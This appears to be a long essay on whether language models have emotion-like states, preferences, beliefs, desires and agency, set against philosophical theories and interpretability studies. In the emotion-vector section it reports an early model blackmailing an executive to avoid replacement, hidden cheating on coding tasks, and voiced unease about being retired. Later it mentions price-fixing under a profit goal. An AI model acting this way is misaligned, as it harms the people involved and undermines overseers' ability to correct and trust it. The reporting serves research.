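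A further experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can also affect what the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant will solve a dice problem, and if it lands tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result. When asked to continue it, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the more pleasant task, whereas the pretrained model usually gave each side about 50%. Post-training had therefore affected how the model continued the user's words, which is hard to explain if post-training changes only how the Assistant speaks.

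### Emotion-like representations

In humans, emotions connect drives to decisions, as when fear makes a person drop everything and run. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something comparable in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. The basic calculation was

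emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity across all emotions

They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional words. In messages where a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector grew more active as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, even though only the number changed.

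To see whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between the 64 activities in every possible pair and order, 4,032 comparisons in all. They turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, putting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly when the model read about them tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

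The researchers then steered the model with one vector at a time while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlations.

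The vectors also affected behavior. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, describes a test in which the model runs a company's email and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, while steering with "calm" made it less common. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in coding tasks that had no honest solution. Sometimes "desperate" increased cheating while the model's written reasoning remained composed, so people who read only the text would have missed the cause.

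These results are good evidence that models use what they learned about human emotions to produce behaviour, not just to describe emotions when asked. They don't establish that the model feels anything, and the mechanism differs from the human one. A frightened person has adrenaline in her blood for minutes, whatever she thinks about next, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model. The vectors reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current token, which may be the emotion of a character in a story, although attention lets the model look back at earlier tokens. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether we can learn anything about emotion in biological brains from such findings.

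The vectors mostly come from pretraining, but post-training changes when they become active. In Sonnet 4.5, it strengthened "brooding" and "gloomy" and weakened "playful" and "enthusiastic". When asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the pretrained model answered that it had no strong sense of self-preservation, while the post-trained model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The more human-sounding concern appeared after post-training here, so how human a motive seems doesn't reliably show whether it came from the pretraining text or from the rewards used in post-training.

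### Can text replace evolved pro-sociality?

Chai and Railton argue that AI agents lack an important safeguard. Selection over many generations gave humans capacities and emotions that favour cooperation, while AI systems start from scratch. Chai and Railton therefore consider it a risk "of unknown dimensions" to create large numbers of autonomous agents without whatever inborn tendencies help people get along and avoid harming each other.

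They mention only in passing that humans produced the training data, but this could make a large difference. If Byrnes is right about imitation, an LLM can acquire kind behaviour without social instincts, because it learns to produce what people with those instincts wrote. The mix of text matters too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data improved the finished assistant's behaviour, while adding descriptions of badly behaved ones worsened it. It also cites evidence that models resist later training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, which would make it especially valuable for them to learn good behaviour at that stage.

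Text is still only a partial substitute for human social drives. It depicts villains as well as decent people, and in experiments on emergent misalignment, training on one narrow task was enough to make models act like the villains. Human social drives can also fail badly, and they include spite and the pursuit of status, but a person's brain keeps producing them throughout life. After training, a standard LLM has no comparable source of reward to keep it considerate. It has only the dispositions already in its weights and whatever the context brings out.

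Chai and Railton suggest that AI agents might also have practical reasons to cooperate. Any agent with goals needs some security and resources to pursue them, so it benefits from rules against coercion and deception, and from stopping any one agent from dominating the rest. Byrnes's view of selfish agents points to a gap in this argument. An agent might gain by following the rules in 95% of situations and learn to do so reliably, but that gives it no reason to follow them in the other 5%. Most people have some inclination to behave well even then, and an AI agent would have to get that inclination from its training.

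Chai and Railton propose giving AI agents an "upbringing" that includes practical experience of ethical problems as well as rules. Parents can build on a child's existing wish for affection and approval, but developers have to create the equivalent during training and then check that the next round of rewards hasn't removed it.

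## Do language models act on beliefs and desires?

On the most influential philosophical account of human action, people act when they do something because of what they want and believe. An LLM agent may have a goal in its prompt, preferences in its weights and a persona that talks about what it wants, but it could have all of these and still never do anything because it wants to. Philosophers disagree about how much this "because" requires, and whether LLMs act in this sense depends largely on the answer.

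### Causing behaviour and predicting it

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for an action is also its cause. The reason consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that the action would serve it. If Anna fills the kettle to make tea, her desire for tea and her belief that tea needs hot water rationalise the action, meaning that they show why it seemed worth doing to her. But she may also want to annoy a flatmate who is waiting for the tap, and that desire would rationalise the action equally well. Only the reason she acted on explains what she did, and Davidson thought that acting on a reason must involve being caused to act by it.

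The belief and desire must also cause the behaviour in the right way. Davidson's example is a climber who wants to get rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he dropped the man by accident. Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right way is.

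Dennett says we can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it will do what is rational given certain beliefs and desires. He calls the last approach the intentional stance. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his view that any system this approach predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To exclude thermometers, Dennett adds that attributing beliefs and desires must explain the system better than its physics or design does. He places no further condition on the system's internal workings.

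Davidson's and Dennett's views can conflict over the same LLM agent. Suppose an agent is told to buy cheap cinema tickets, and it buys the cheapest one every week for a year. We can predict its purchases very well by assuming that it wants cheap tickets and knows the prices. But suppose the model picks the first ticket on the page, and every site it visits lists the cheapest first. On Davidson's account, the low price was never the agent's reason for buying a ticket, because nothing in the agent that represented the price caused the purchase. A follower of Dennett could test the agent on a site that sorts by title, where the prediction would fail. But if the agent never visits such a site, attributing that desire and knowledge to it remains just as useful.

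Each of an agent's choices could also have a suitable cause even though the choices together fit no stable set of desires. For example, the agent's representation of the price might cause one purchase, but after a slight change in the wording of the request, the agent might choose by the comfort of the seats. Davidson would hesitate to attribute beliefs and desires here too, because he thought we can attribute them only to someone who is largely coherent. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, notes that accounts based on behaviour require some coherence from the start, whereas a system could have real internal representations that conflict. He argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent.

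Dennett seems to have adopted a stricter standard for minds late in his career. According to *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, he suggested in 2017 that genuine minds must have parts with their own simpler forms of caring and agency. The speaker thinks AlphaGo, and perhaps LLMs, lack such parts.

### Butlin on reinforcement learning

Another way to decide whether a system is an agent is to look at how it learned. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, which defines action as behaviour controlled by thought. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and pecking in that state brings food. The bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. Dretske says that the state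 now represents red pellets and that the pecking is an action.

Dennett objected that evolution or design might serve the same function as learning. Butlin answers that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that the requirement needs more defence than this.

He himself objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories through supervised learning, in which the system is given the correct answer after every attempt. Training gave it patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" when those patterns occur because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although it pursues no goal. It has a function, but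 so does a heart, which is not an agent.

AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, what the system does now affects the situation it faces later, and the training rewards it for using this. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to the error

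R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This is the prediction error from dopamine research, with R as the reward, but it covers actions as well as situations. Here, a′ is the best action in the next situation, s′.

Suppose a system playing a game can take a coin worth 2 points, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing that opens a room with a prize of 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system adds half of each error to its estimate. The first time it takes the key and then the prize, the estimate for taking the prize rises to 5. The next time it takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the key rises to 2.25. This is higher than the coin's value of 2, although taking the key earns no points itself.

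Butlin calls a system's behaviour instrumental when the system produces an output because that output helps it do well later. He concludes that reinforcement learners such as DQN are agents in a minimal sense and that supervised learners are not. The forum post *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* makes a similar contrast. An agent may need thousands of intermediate steps before it earns any reward, whereas a predictor is graded on each prediction immediately and has no apparent incentive to take intermediate steps in the world.

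On this account, whether a system has a goal depends on its history, so two LLMs that behave the same way could differ in whether they have one. Developers often train a small model to imitate transcripts written by a larger one. If the large model learned by reinforcement to take the key and the small one learned by copying, they could play identically, but only the large one would have learned from the results of taking it. Dennett would treat them alike. One could reply that the small model inherits its goal from the large one, but then its goal depends partly on another system's history.

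### Acting for reasons

DQN takes the key because it has learned that this action is valuable in this situation, without representing that keys open doors. Psychologists call such control habitual. Goal-directed control combines a representation of what each action leads to with a separate representation of how good that outcome is. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent by pairing them with illness. When the rats next had the lever, it no longer delivered pellets, but those that had not practised too much still pressed it less. They seemed to combine what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets.

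Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial systems can also move from acting on habit to acting on something like reasons. Some use a model of their environment to work out where each available action would lead before they choose. Such a system could represent that the key opens the room and that the room contains 10 points. As Dung reports the argument, these facts count in favour of taking the key, given the system's goals, and the system acts on them.

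Dung thinks this shows only that the system has goal-directed control. A person's brain also calculates how to move her arm around a cup, but she doesn't know about these calculations and can't reflect on them, and they aren't her reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can examine its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Its beliefs must be separable from its motives, so that the same information can serve different goals, and they must change in response to evidence. He leaves open whether less sophisticated systems could have reasons of their own in some other way. Many animals would qualify under Butlin's proposal but not under Dung's.

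### Three kinds of system

Pretraining is close to supervised learning, since the model's predictions don't affect the text it receives next. When the model is in use, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but pretraining didn't reward it for exploiting this. Butlin says that even if AlexNet's outputs affected its later inputs, its learning method could not take advantage of this.

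Dung does attribute a goal to such models, since he thinks the best way to predict a sufficiently complex one is to assume that it aims at accurate text prediction. The beliefs and desires in its stories belong to the characters. When the model wrote about David's lukewarm reference for Linda, its representation of what David wanted may well have caused the words, but David's wish for the job rationalises David's actions and gives the model no reason to write anything. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating the statements of chat assistants similarly, as role-play. According to *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Shanahan and colleagues allow us to attribute beliefs and desires as long as we understand them as part of a fiction.

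Reinforcement learning strengthens the case that a model acts on beliefs and desires. If a whole answer earns one reward, the model can learn to write an early step because of what it makes possible later, much as DQN learned to take the key. Butlin applied his view to LLMs in a 2024 paper. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, he counts chatbots with this training as agents, but only in a limited way. Each reward applies to a single reply, so the model learns to choose tokens that serve the reply but doesn't learn to choose replies for their effect on the conversation. Training on long tasks with tools, which has since become common, removes much of this limit. Butlin regards chatbots without reinforcement learning as borderline cases that might still qualify if they learn systematically enough from their context.

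The harness gives an LLM agent another way to use the results of one attempt in the next, without any change in the weights. Butlin's clearest case is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own failed attempts in writing and uses the evaluation when it tries again. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) instead require that a system's history, adaptive repertoire and environment always influence both its actions and its goals, and that its actions and goals in turn alter all three. They concluded that the LLMs of the time were not yet agents. An LLM agent that adjusts its methods but takes its goal from the prompt would meet only part of this requirement.

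Some LLM agents also search forward. In one design, the model suggests moves and estimates how good the results would be, while ordinary code explores the tree of possibilities and picks a branch. This satisfies Butlin's condition, but only for the whole system, because the model alone doesn't make the choice. In another design, the model writes out what would happen if it booked the early train or the late one, then books one of them. This counts as acting for reasons only if the written comparison affects the booking. A researcher could test this as with the rats, by changing one fact in the text, such as the meeting time, and seeing whether the agent books a different train.

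### When is a stored goal a desire?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, according to almost every leading theory of belief and desire, some LLM agents already have both. They mainly discuss the 25 characters of Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character has a biography and a growing file of memories in plain English. The program retrieves the memories that seem important or relevant and asks an LLM what the character should do. One character began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited the others, asked what they would like to do and used their suggestions.

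For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the character believes whatever the sentences in her memory file state, and she desires whatever the file gives as her goals. Their case rests on several theories at once:

- On a dispositional theory, to desire a party is to be disposed to do what would bring one about if one's beliefs were true, and the character has this disposition.
- On Dennett's view, the goal is what unifies a long list of conversations that would otherwise seem unrelated.
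- On Jerry Fodor's theory, a belief or desire is an internal representation with the right causal powers. The sentences in the file qualify, so the character's language of thought is English.

They concede some theories give a different result. If desiring something requires a tendency to feel pleasure at the thought of it, a system without consciousness has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks full belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so on his view a language agent without consciousness would be a borderline believer.

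Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rule out anything whose every movement is explained by someone else's beliefs and desires about that movement. Without this condition, a marionette that moves as if it wanted to dance could count as having a mind. The condition also excludes fictional characters and corporations, since a corporation's employees decide on its actions. It doesn't exclude the party planner, because nobody running the program had any view about whom she should invite next.

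Butlin accepts that the Smallville characters are agents and that they represent their goals, but he denies that this is enough for desire. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a state that makes him switch on any radio he finds. Radioman doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good about radios being on. The state combines with his beliefs to produce behaviour, as a desire would, but intuitively it gives him no reason to switch the radios on.

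Butlin draws two further conditions from this. The first concerns practical reasoning, which is working out what to do to reach one's objectives. A process counts as practical reasoning only if choosing effective actions is part of its function. An LLM's original function is to predict text, and whether training has also given it the function of choosing effective actions is an empirical question. If the model only imitates how a party planner would talk, it may help bring the party about without having reasoned about how to hold it.

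The other condition is that a system acquires and revises its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. In people, rewards shape many desires together, and frustration pushes people to give up conflicting aims. People can also endorse or repress a desire on reflection. The Smallville characters don't meet this condition. Their designers wrote their goals, and when the characters reflect, they draw conclusions from their memories but don't change those goals.

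This is a good description of how adult desires develop, but it may be too strict as a requirement. A newborn hasn't reflected on its hunger, yet few people would deny that it wants milk. Radioman also differs from the party planner in that his urge is unconnected to anything else he cares about, while her goal shapes a whole day of plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on this integration to distinguish her goal from a mere compulsion.

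The Smallville characters may no longer be the best test. They ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their goals were sentences in a file. A heavily post-trained assistant also has preferences in its weights, such as those Sofroniew and colleagues measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One training process shaped those preferences together, which comes closer to meeting Butlin's second condition, although the model can't revise them after its release.

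Whether a language agent acts on the desires written in its files depends on whether those sentences cause its behaviour. Labelling a file "desires" doesn't show that they do, since engineers have long built software with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a review of recent work, found only a few systems that learn their desires from data. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that language agents are predictable in the way people are, because they pursue goals that anyone can read. But if the model's trained preferences sometimes override the written goal, people who rely on reading it will think the agent is safer than it is.

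### What the words refer to

A belief has to be about something, as the belief that the film starts at eight is about the film. Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding objection (1990) is that symbols can't get their meaning only from other symbols. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more words the learner doesn't understand. A bare LLM seems to be in the learner's position. Davidson raised a related doubt about the Turing test, which is that one can't tell from a text-only conversation whether the machine's words have any connection with things.

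One answer is that text carries a lot of information about what it describes, and models extract it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", from the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to use the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they altered the model's internal representation of the board, its next moves tended to fit the altered position, so the model was also using this information.

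Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions that philosophers have set for mental representation and conclude that LLMs satisfy all of them. For example, some theories require representations to share the structure of what they represent, and studies have found this in LLMs for colours and directions. A model trained on Othello games is a favourable case, however, because the moves completely determine the board. A sceptic can also object that the model's internal structure would fit any 64 things in the same arrangement, so structure alone doesn't make it represent an Othello board.

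Another answer starts from how people's words refer to things. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he could talk about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because others in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that an LLM's words may similarly refer to things through the people who wrote its training text. This is a better argument that an LLM's words refer than that it has beliefs, since a parrot could repeat the word "elm" without any thought of elms.

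LLM agents have more contact with the world than bare models. If an agent has noted that a film starts at eight and the booking site rejects that time, it can correct the note. Many current models also take in images. AI & Humanity Lab's *Does anything matter to an LLM?*, another talk abstract, suggests that a theory of meaning needs systems that can succeed or fail and evaluate their own actions accordingly. If so, Butlin's question about goals and Harnad's about meaning are closely connected, and agents have a stronger claim than bare models to both goals and meaning.

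Even if LLMs represent the world, they may still lack desires. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for representation quite strong, but they remain undecided about whether LLMs have stable enough dispositions to act. They regard LLMs' behaviour in games as suggestive but not decisive.

### Planning a rhyme

Davidson's account requires inner causes, and researchers can look for them directly. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

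If this is right, a representation of the word that should end the line helped cause the words before it. This resembles choosing means to an end, and it happened without a written plan. It is still much less than a desire, because the goal is a single word and lasts for only one line, and the experiment doesn't show that the model would pursue a rhyme despite obstacles.

Later studies have made the tests stricter. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between finding information about a coming rhyme in a model's activity and showing that the model uses it. Suppose a first line ends in "fright" and the model will end the next one with "night". If a probe can predict the rhyme much better from activity at the line break than from activity elsewhere, the activity at the line break is compatible with a plan. To show that the model uses this activity, researchers must replace it with activity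 from a poem with a different rhyme and check whether the ending changes to match.

*What's the plan?* (2026) adds that planning also requires the model to represent the rhyme early and to produce words in the middle of the line that help to reach it. The study intervened on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and found evidence of implicit planning in both rhyming and question answering. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a mechanism that needs less foresight. About halfway through the second line, the model detects that the end is approaching and retrieves the sound it must match from the end of the first line. A model could rhyme this way without having chosen the rhyming word at the start of the line.

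The most sceptical result so far comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which repeated parts of the Anthropic study on small open models. Changing the activity at the line break did not affect the rhyme in any of seven test conditions, which covered 444 rhyme pairs and 8,640 lines of verse. A separate method, copying activity from one poem into another, also found no effect there. These models chose the rhyme only when they wrote it. Interventions at one other position had a detectable effect in all seven conditions, but the effect was large enough to matter for what the model wrote in only two. That position is also where any artificial change has the most influence, so steering a model toward a word doesn't show that the model had planned one.

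*Planning or Improvisation?* estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the small models, so the results from those models don't refute the finding about Haiku. Other work suggests that planning gets stronger with model size. Even in Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

It is also unclear how far findings about rhyme apply to planning in general. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) used the same tools to look for plans in small models on other subjects, including code and cooking, and found none. Rhyming sounds have clear features of their own, probably because the web contains so many poems and nursery rhymes. A model may plan its code in a way that these tools can't detect. Most of the evidence about whether an LLM agent plans, for example when it books a trip, therefore still comes from what it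 writes and does.

### Assuming a mind in advance

Evidence from behaviour depends on how people interpret it, and people tend to assume that there is a mind behind fluent text because, until recently, only humans could hold a fluent conversation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and notes that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it. This is a problem for anyone who applies Dennett's test casually. The test requires that attributing beliefs and desires predict behaviour better than the alternatives do, and finding the attribution natural is no evidence that it does.

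Researchers also describe language models in human terms. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) used an automatic measure of whether a sentence treats a system more like a person or a thing. By December 2024, 48% of the abstracts of papers mentioning LLMs contained human-like descriptions, up from just over 40% in January 2023. Much of this may be only a manner of speaking, as when engineers say that a program "thinks" a file is missing.

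de Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, looked at what papers assume. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, he analysed 315 AI papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026 and found that 57% took it for granted that LLMs have human-like traits. Of the 47 papers that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that LLMs have them. These figures don't show that the conclusions are false. Journals and authors may also prefer positive results, and de Wynter used an LLM to select the papers.

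His main objection is to the logic. If a study assumes that a model has fear and then designs a test to bring the fear out, a positive result only repeats the assumption, and a negative result is ambiguous because either the assumption or the test could be wrong. To illustrate this, he built a tiny neural network inside the strategy game *Age of Empires II*, using goats standing on grass or bridges to represent zeros and ones. He argues that the 667,000 people of Greater Boston could in principle carry out an LLM's calculations by text message and produce the same answers, but nobody would say that Boston was afraid.

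This argument works against people who are persuaded by the chat interface, but less well against Dennett or Davidson. A consistent follower of Dennett would attribute beliefs to the message-passing system if that were the best way to predict its answers, however strange this sounds. Someone who requires inner causes would look for them in the messages. De Wynter doesn't claim to know whether LLMs have such traits. He recommends starting from the "null" assumption that an LLM is nothing special and reporting what it does under stated conditions. He also adapts Morgan's canon, a rule from nineteenth-century animal research against explaining behaviour by higher mental processes when simpler ones are enough.

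Animal research also shows that too much caution can mislead. The ethologist Robert Hinde observed that fear of anthropomorphism had led his colleagues to reject many interesting phenomena, and Frans de Waal called this attitude "anthropodenial". The rhyming experiments avoid both mistakes fairly well. The researchers stated in advance which word should appear if the model had a plan and they replaced it. In the small open models, that word did not appear.

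## Does agency require a living body?

Davidson and Dennett both start from a system's behaviour and ask what explains it, whereas enactivists first ask how the system comes to exist and what maintains it. On the enactivists' theory, a bacterium is a clearer case of an agent than the most capable LLM because it has to act in certain ways to stay alive, even though few people would credit it with beliefs.

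### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), compared definitions of agency from AI, robotics and biology. The definitions roughly agree that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this into three conditions:

- Individuality: the system produces and maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
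- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its interaction with those surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates this interaction by norms of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three. Its metabolism builds the molecules that carry it out and the membrane that holds them together. Because the cell has to keep this process going, sugar is good for it and a poison that damages the membrane is bad for it, regardless of what any observer thinks. It also acts accordingly. *E. coli*, for example, swims in short runs separated by random turns, and it turns less often while the sugar concentration is rising.

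Many things fail the individuality condition. An office worker's desk, lamp and computer form one workplace only because it suits her to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every individual needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Some things must therefore mark themselves off, and living things do. Most robots don't mark themselves off, and people call a robot one thing because its parts are bolted together and its designer finds the whole useful.

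Interactional asymmetry doesn't depend on where the energy comes from. A gliding bird gets most of its motion from the wind, but it steers with small movements of its wings. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) gives a more extreme example. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule but can set millions of people moving to another country. Pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. A mousetrap also responds to a light touch with a much larger movement, so this disproportion alone doesn't make something an agent. Barandiaran thinks agents differ from other physical systems because they use a constant flow of energy to maintain their own organisation.

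People pursue many goals that have little to do with staying alive. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) explain these goals by a second kind of self-maintenance, in which a person's habits sustain one another. Someone who runs every morning goes to bed early and makes friends with other runners, and both make the next run more likely. Over time she becomes a runner, and a missed week counts as a failure by her own standards. However, something can serve a person's norms without being her action. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient benefits, but the nurse is the one who acts.

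### The case against language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions mainly to ChatGPT. They conclude that it fails individuality and normativity, and partly fails interactional asymmetry.

The model doesn't meet the individuality condition because people build it, power it and keep it running, and its own activity contributes nothing to this. Answering a prompt doesn't change its weights. They add that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform that text, or the hardware, though the hardware works the same way whatever program it runs.

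ChatGPT fails the normativity condition because its standards come from outside, through the loss function and the rewards that developers choose. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food will die, but answering badly doesn't make a model any more likely to break down. As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that LLMs don't notice their own mistakes until someone asks about them. This is no longer a good argument, since reasoning models often correct themselves partway through a solution. But they learned to do so from rewards that developers designed, so the main argument, that a model's standards come from outside, still holds.

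Barandiaran and Almendros also say that ChatGPT has no concern for, or awareness of, whether it achieves a goal. Their theory can't require awareness, because a bacterium presumably has none. "Concern" must therefore mean only that the system's continued existence depends on how it acts.

They judge LLMs less harshly on interactional asymmetry. They compare an LLM to something rolling down a slope after a push from the prompt. But each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it partly reshapes the slope. A harness strengthens this effect. They liken the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some of his agency by leaving himself notes and photographs.

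### An agent that runs for days

Barandiaran and Almendros know that developers give LLMs longer memories, planning routines, ways to check their own work, tools and other agents to work with. They don't think these additions produce a genuine agent. Suppose, though, that an LLM agent runs an online shop for two weeks with a browser, a file of notes and a scheduler that restarts it every hour.

This agent comes much closer to interactional asymmetry than ChatGPT. It decides when to check the orders, changes a price, sees how sales respond and changes the price again. By the ninth day, the owner's original instruction explains little about what the agent does in any given hour. Its reliance on other people for electricity doesn't necessarily count against it, since a gliding bird also relies on the wind for most of its motion. Barandiaran and Almendros could still reply that real agents regulate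 their interactions by norms of their own, so the agent can't fully meet this condition unless it also meets normativity.

They also doubt that such agents are reliable without supervision. In their example, an LLM bakes a cake with 98% accuracy, but a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour still ends up in the fridge. If a recipe has 50 steps and each goes right 98% of the time, the chance of no mistakes is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An agent that inspects the mixture after each step can do much better. Such an agent corrects its behaviour by a standard, although the person who asked for the cake chose that standard.

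Now suppose the shop agent must pay for its server out of its sales. If the money runs out, it stops, so low sales are bad for it roughly as a lack of sugar is bad for a bacterium. This is probably as close as an LLM agent can get to normativity with current technology. But the sugar a bacterium finds becomes part of the machinery that finds more sugar, whereas the shop agent's income only pays for the server. Its interest in income comes from its prompt and training. If the owner told it to give everything away, it might do so just as carefully until the server shut down.

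Stopping is also not much like dying, because the agent's files stay on a disk and the owner can restart it a year later in the same state. Some bacteria can also lie dormant for years as spores, but the bacterium makes the spore itself, and a spore doesn't last indefinitely.

Individuality remains the hardest condition for the shop agent to meet. It comes closest through its notes, which can work something like habits. Suppose it writes that customers complain about late parcels, and so begins each morning by checking deliveries. The checks lead to more notes about parcels, which keep the routine going, much as a person's habits sustain one another. But unlike a habit, which weakens without practice, a file stays the same if nobody opens it. The shop's owner also determines where the agent begins and ends, by deciding which files belong to it, and can give them all to another copy.

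### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call an LLM a language automaton, or a "library-that-talks". An automaton can carry out complicated operations without supervision, but it doesn't set its own norms. They don't conclude that LLMs are trivial, and they reject the popular description of LLMs as "stochastic parrots", partly because real parrots are living agents that adapt to their surroundings.

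They distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. An operation is a process that someone can interpret as leading to an end state. An action also has a purpose that comes from the agent itself. A task, such as buying a cinema ticket, is something a machine can carry out as an operation and a person as an action. When an LLM agent buys a ticket, it follows the same steps in the same order as a person would, but on this view it has no purpose of its own in doing so.

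Barandiaran and Almendros explain the sensible order of the steps by saying that an LLM's behaviour is purpose-structured. Its training text is full of people pursuing purposes, and the model reproduces the structure of what they wrote. Post-training then makes the behaviour purpose-bounded, meaning that it mostly stays within limits that people find acceptable and can make sense of. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described AI as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros reverse this and describe LLMs as intelligence without agency. They say the intelligence comes from the many people who wrote the text.

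The user supplies part of the mind that an LLM seems to have. People often rehearse conversations with absent friends and imagine the replies. With ChatGPT, the replies come from outside, but the user still imagines that someone is giving them. LLMs can also become part of the user's own agency. When a program keeps suggesting how a sentence might end, the writer may accept a phrase as exactly what she meant, even though she had not thought of it yet. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly in the writer and partly in the program.

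They suggest that the lack of genuine agency might be a safety feature, since a system that can create its own norms can also revolt. This is only partly reassuring. The Claude model that fixed prices when its operators asked for maximum profit didn't need norms of its own, because it could have learned the behavior from text about business, which contains many examples of people being dishonest to achieve a goal.

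### Active inference

Active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, also connects agency with staying alive, but it applies more easily to machines. It starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise its model of the world or act to make the input match the prediction. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview by Filan, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit gives the example of reaching for tea. He predicts that he will soon be holding a cup. Since he isn't holding one yet, he can either drop the prediction or make it true by moving his hand.

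The quantity that the brain reduces, according to the theory, is variational free energy. Wen gives it as

F(Q, o) = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o | s)]

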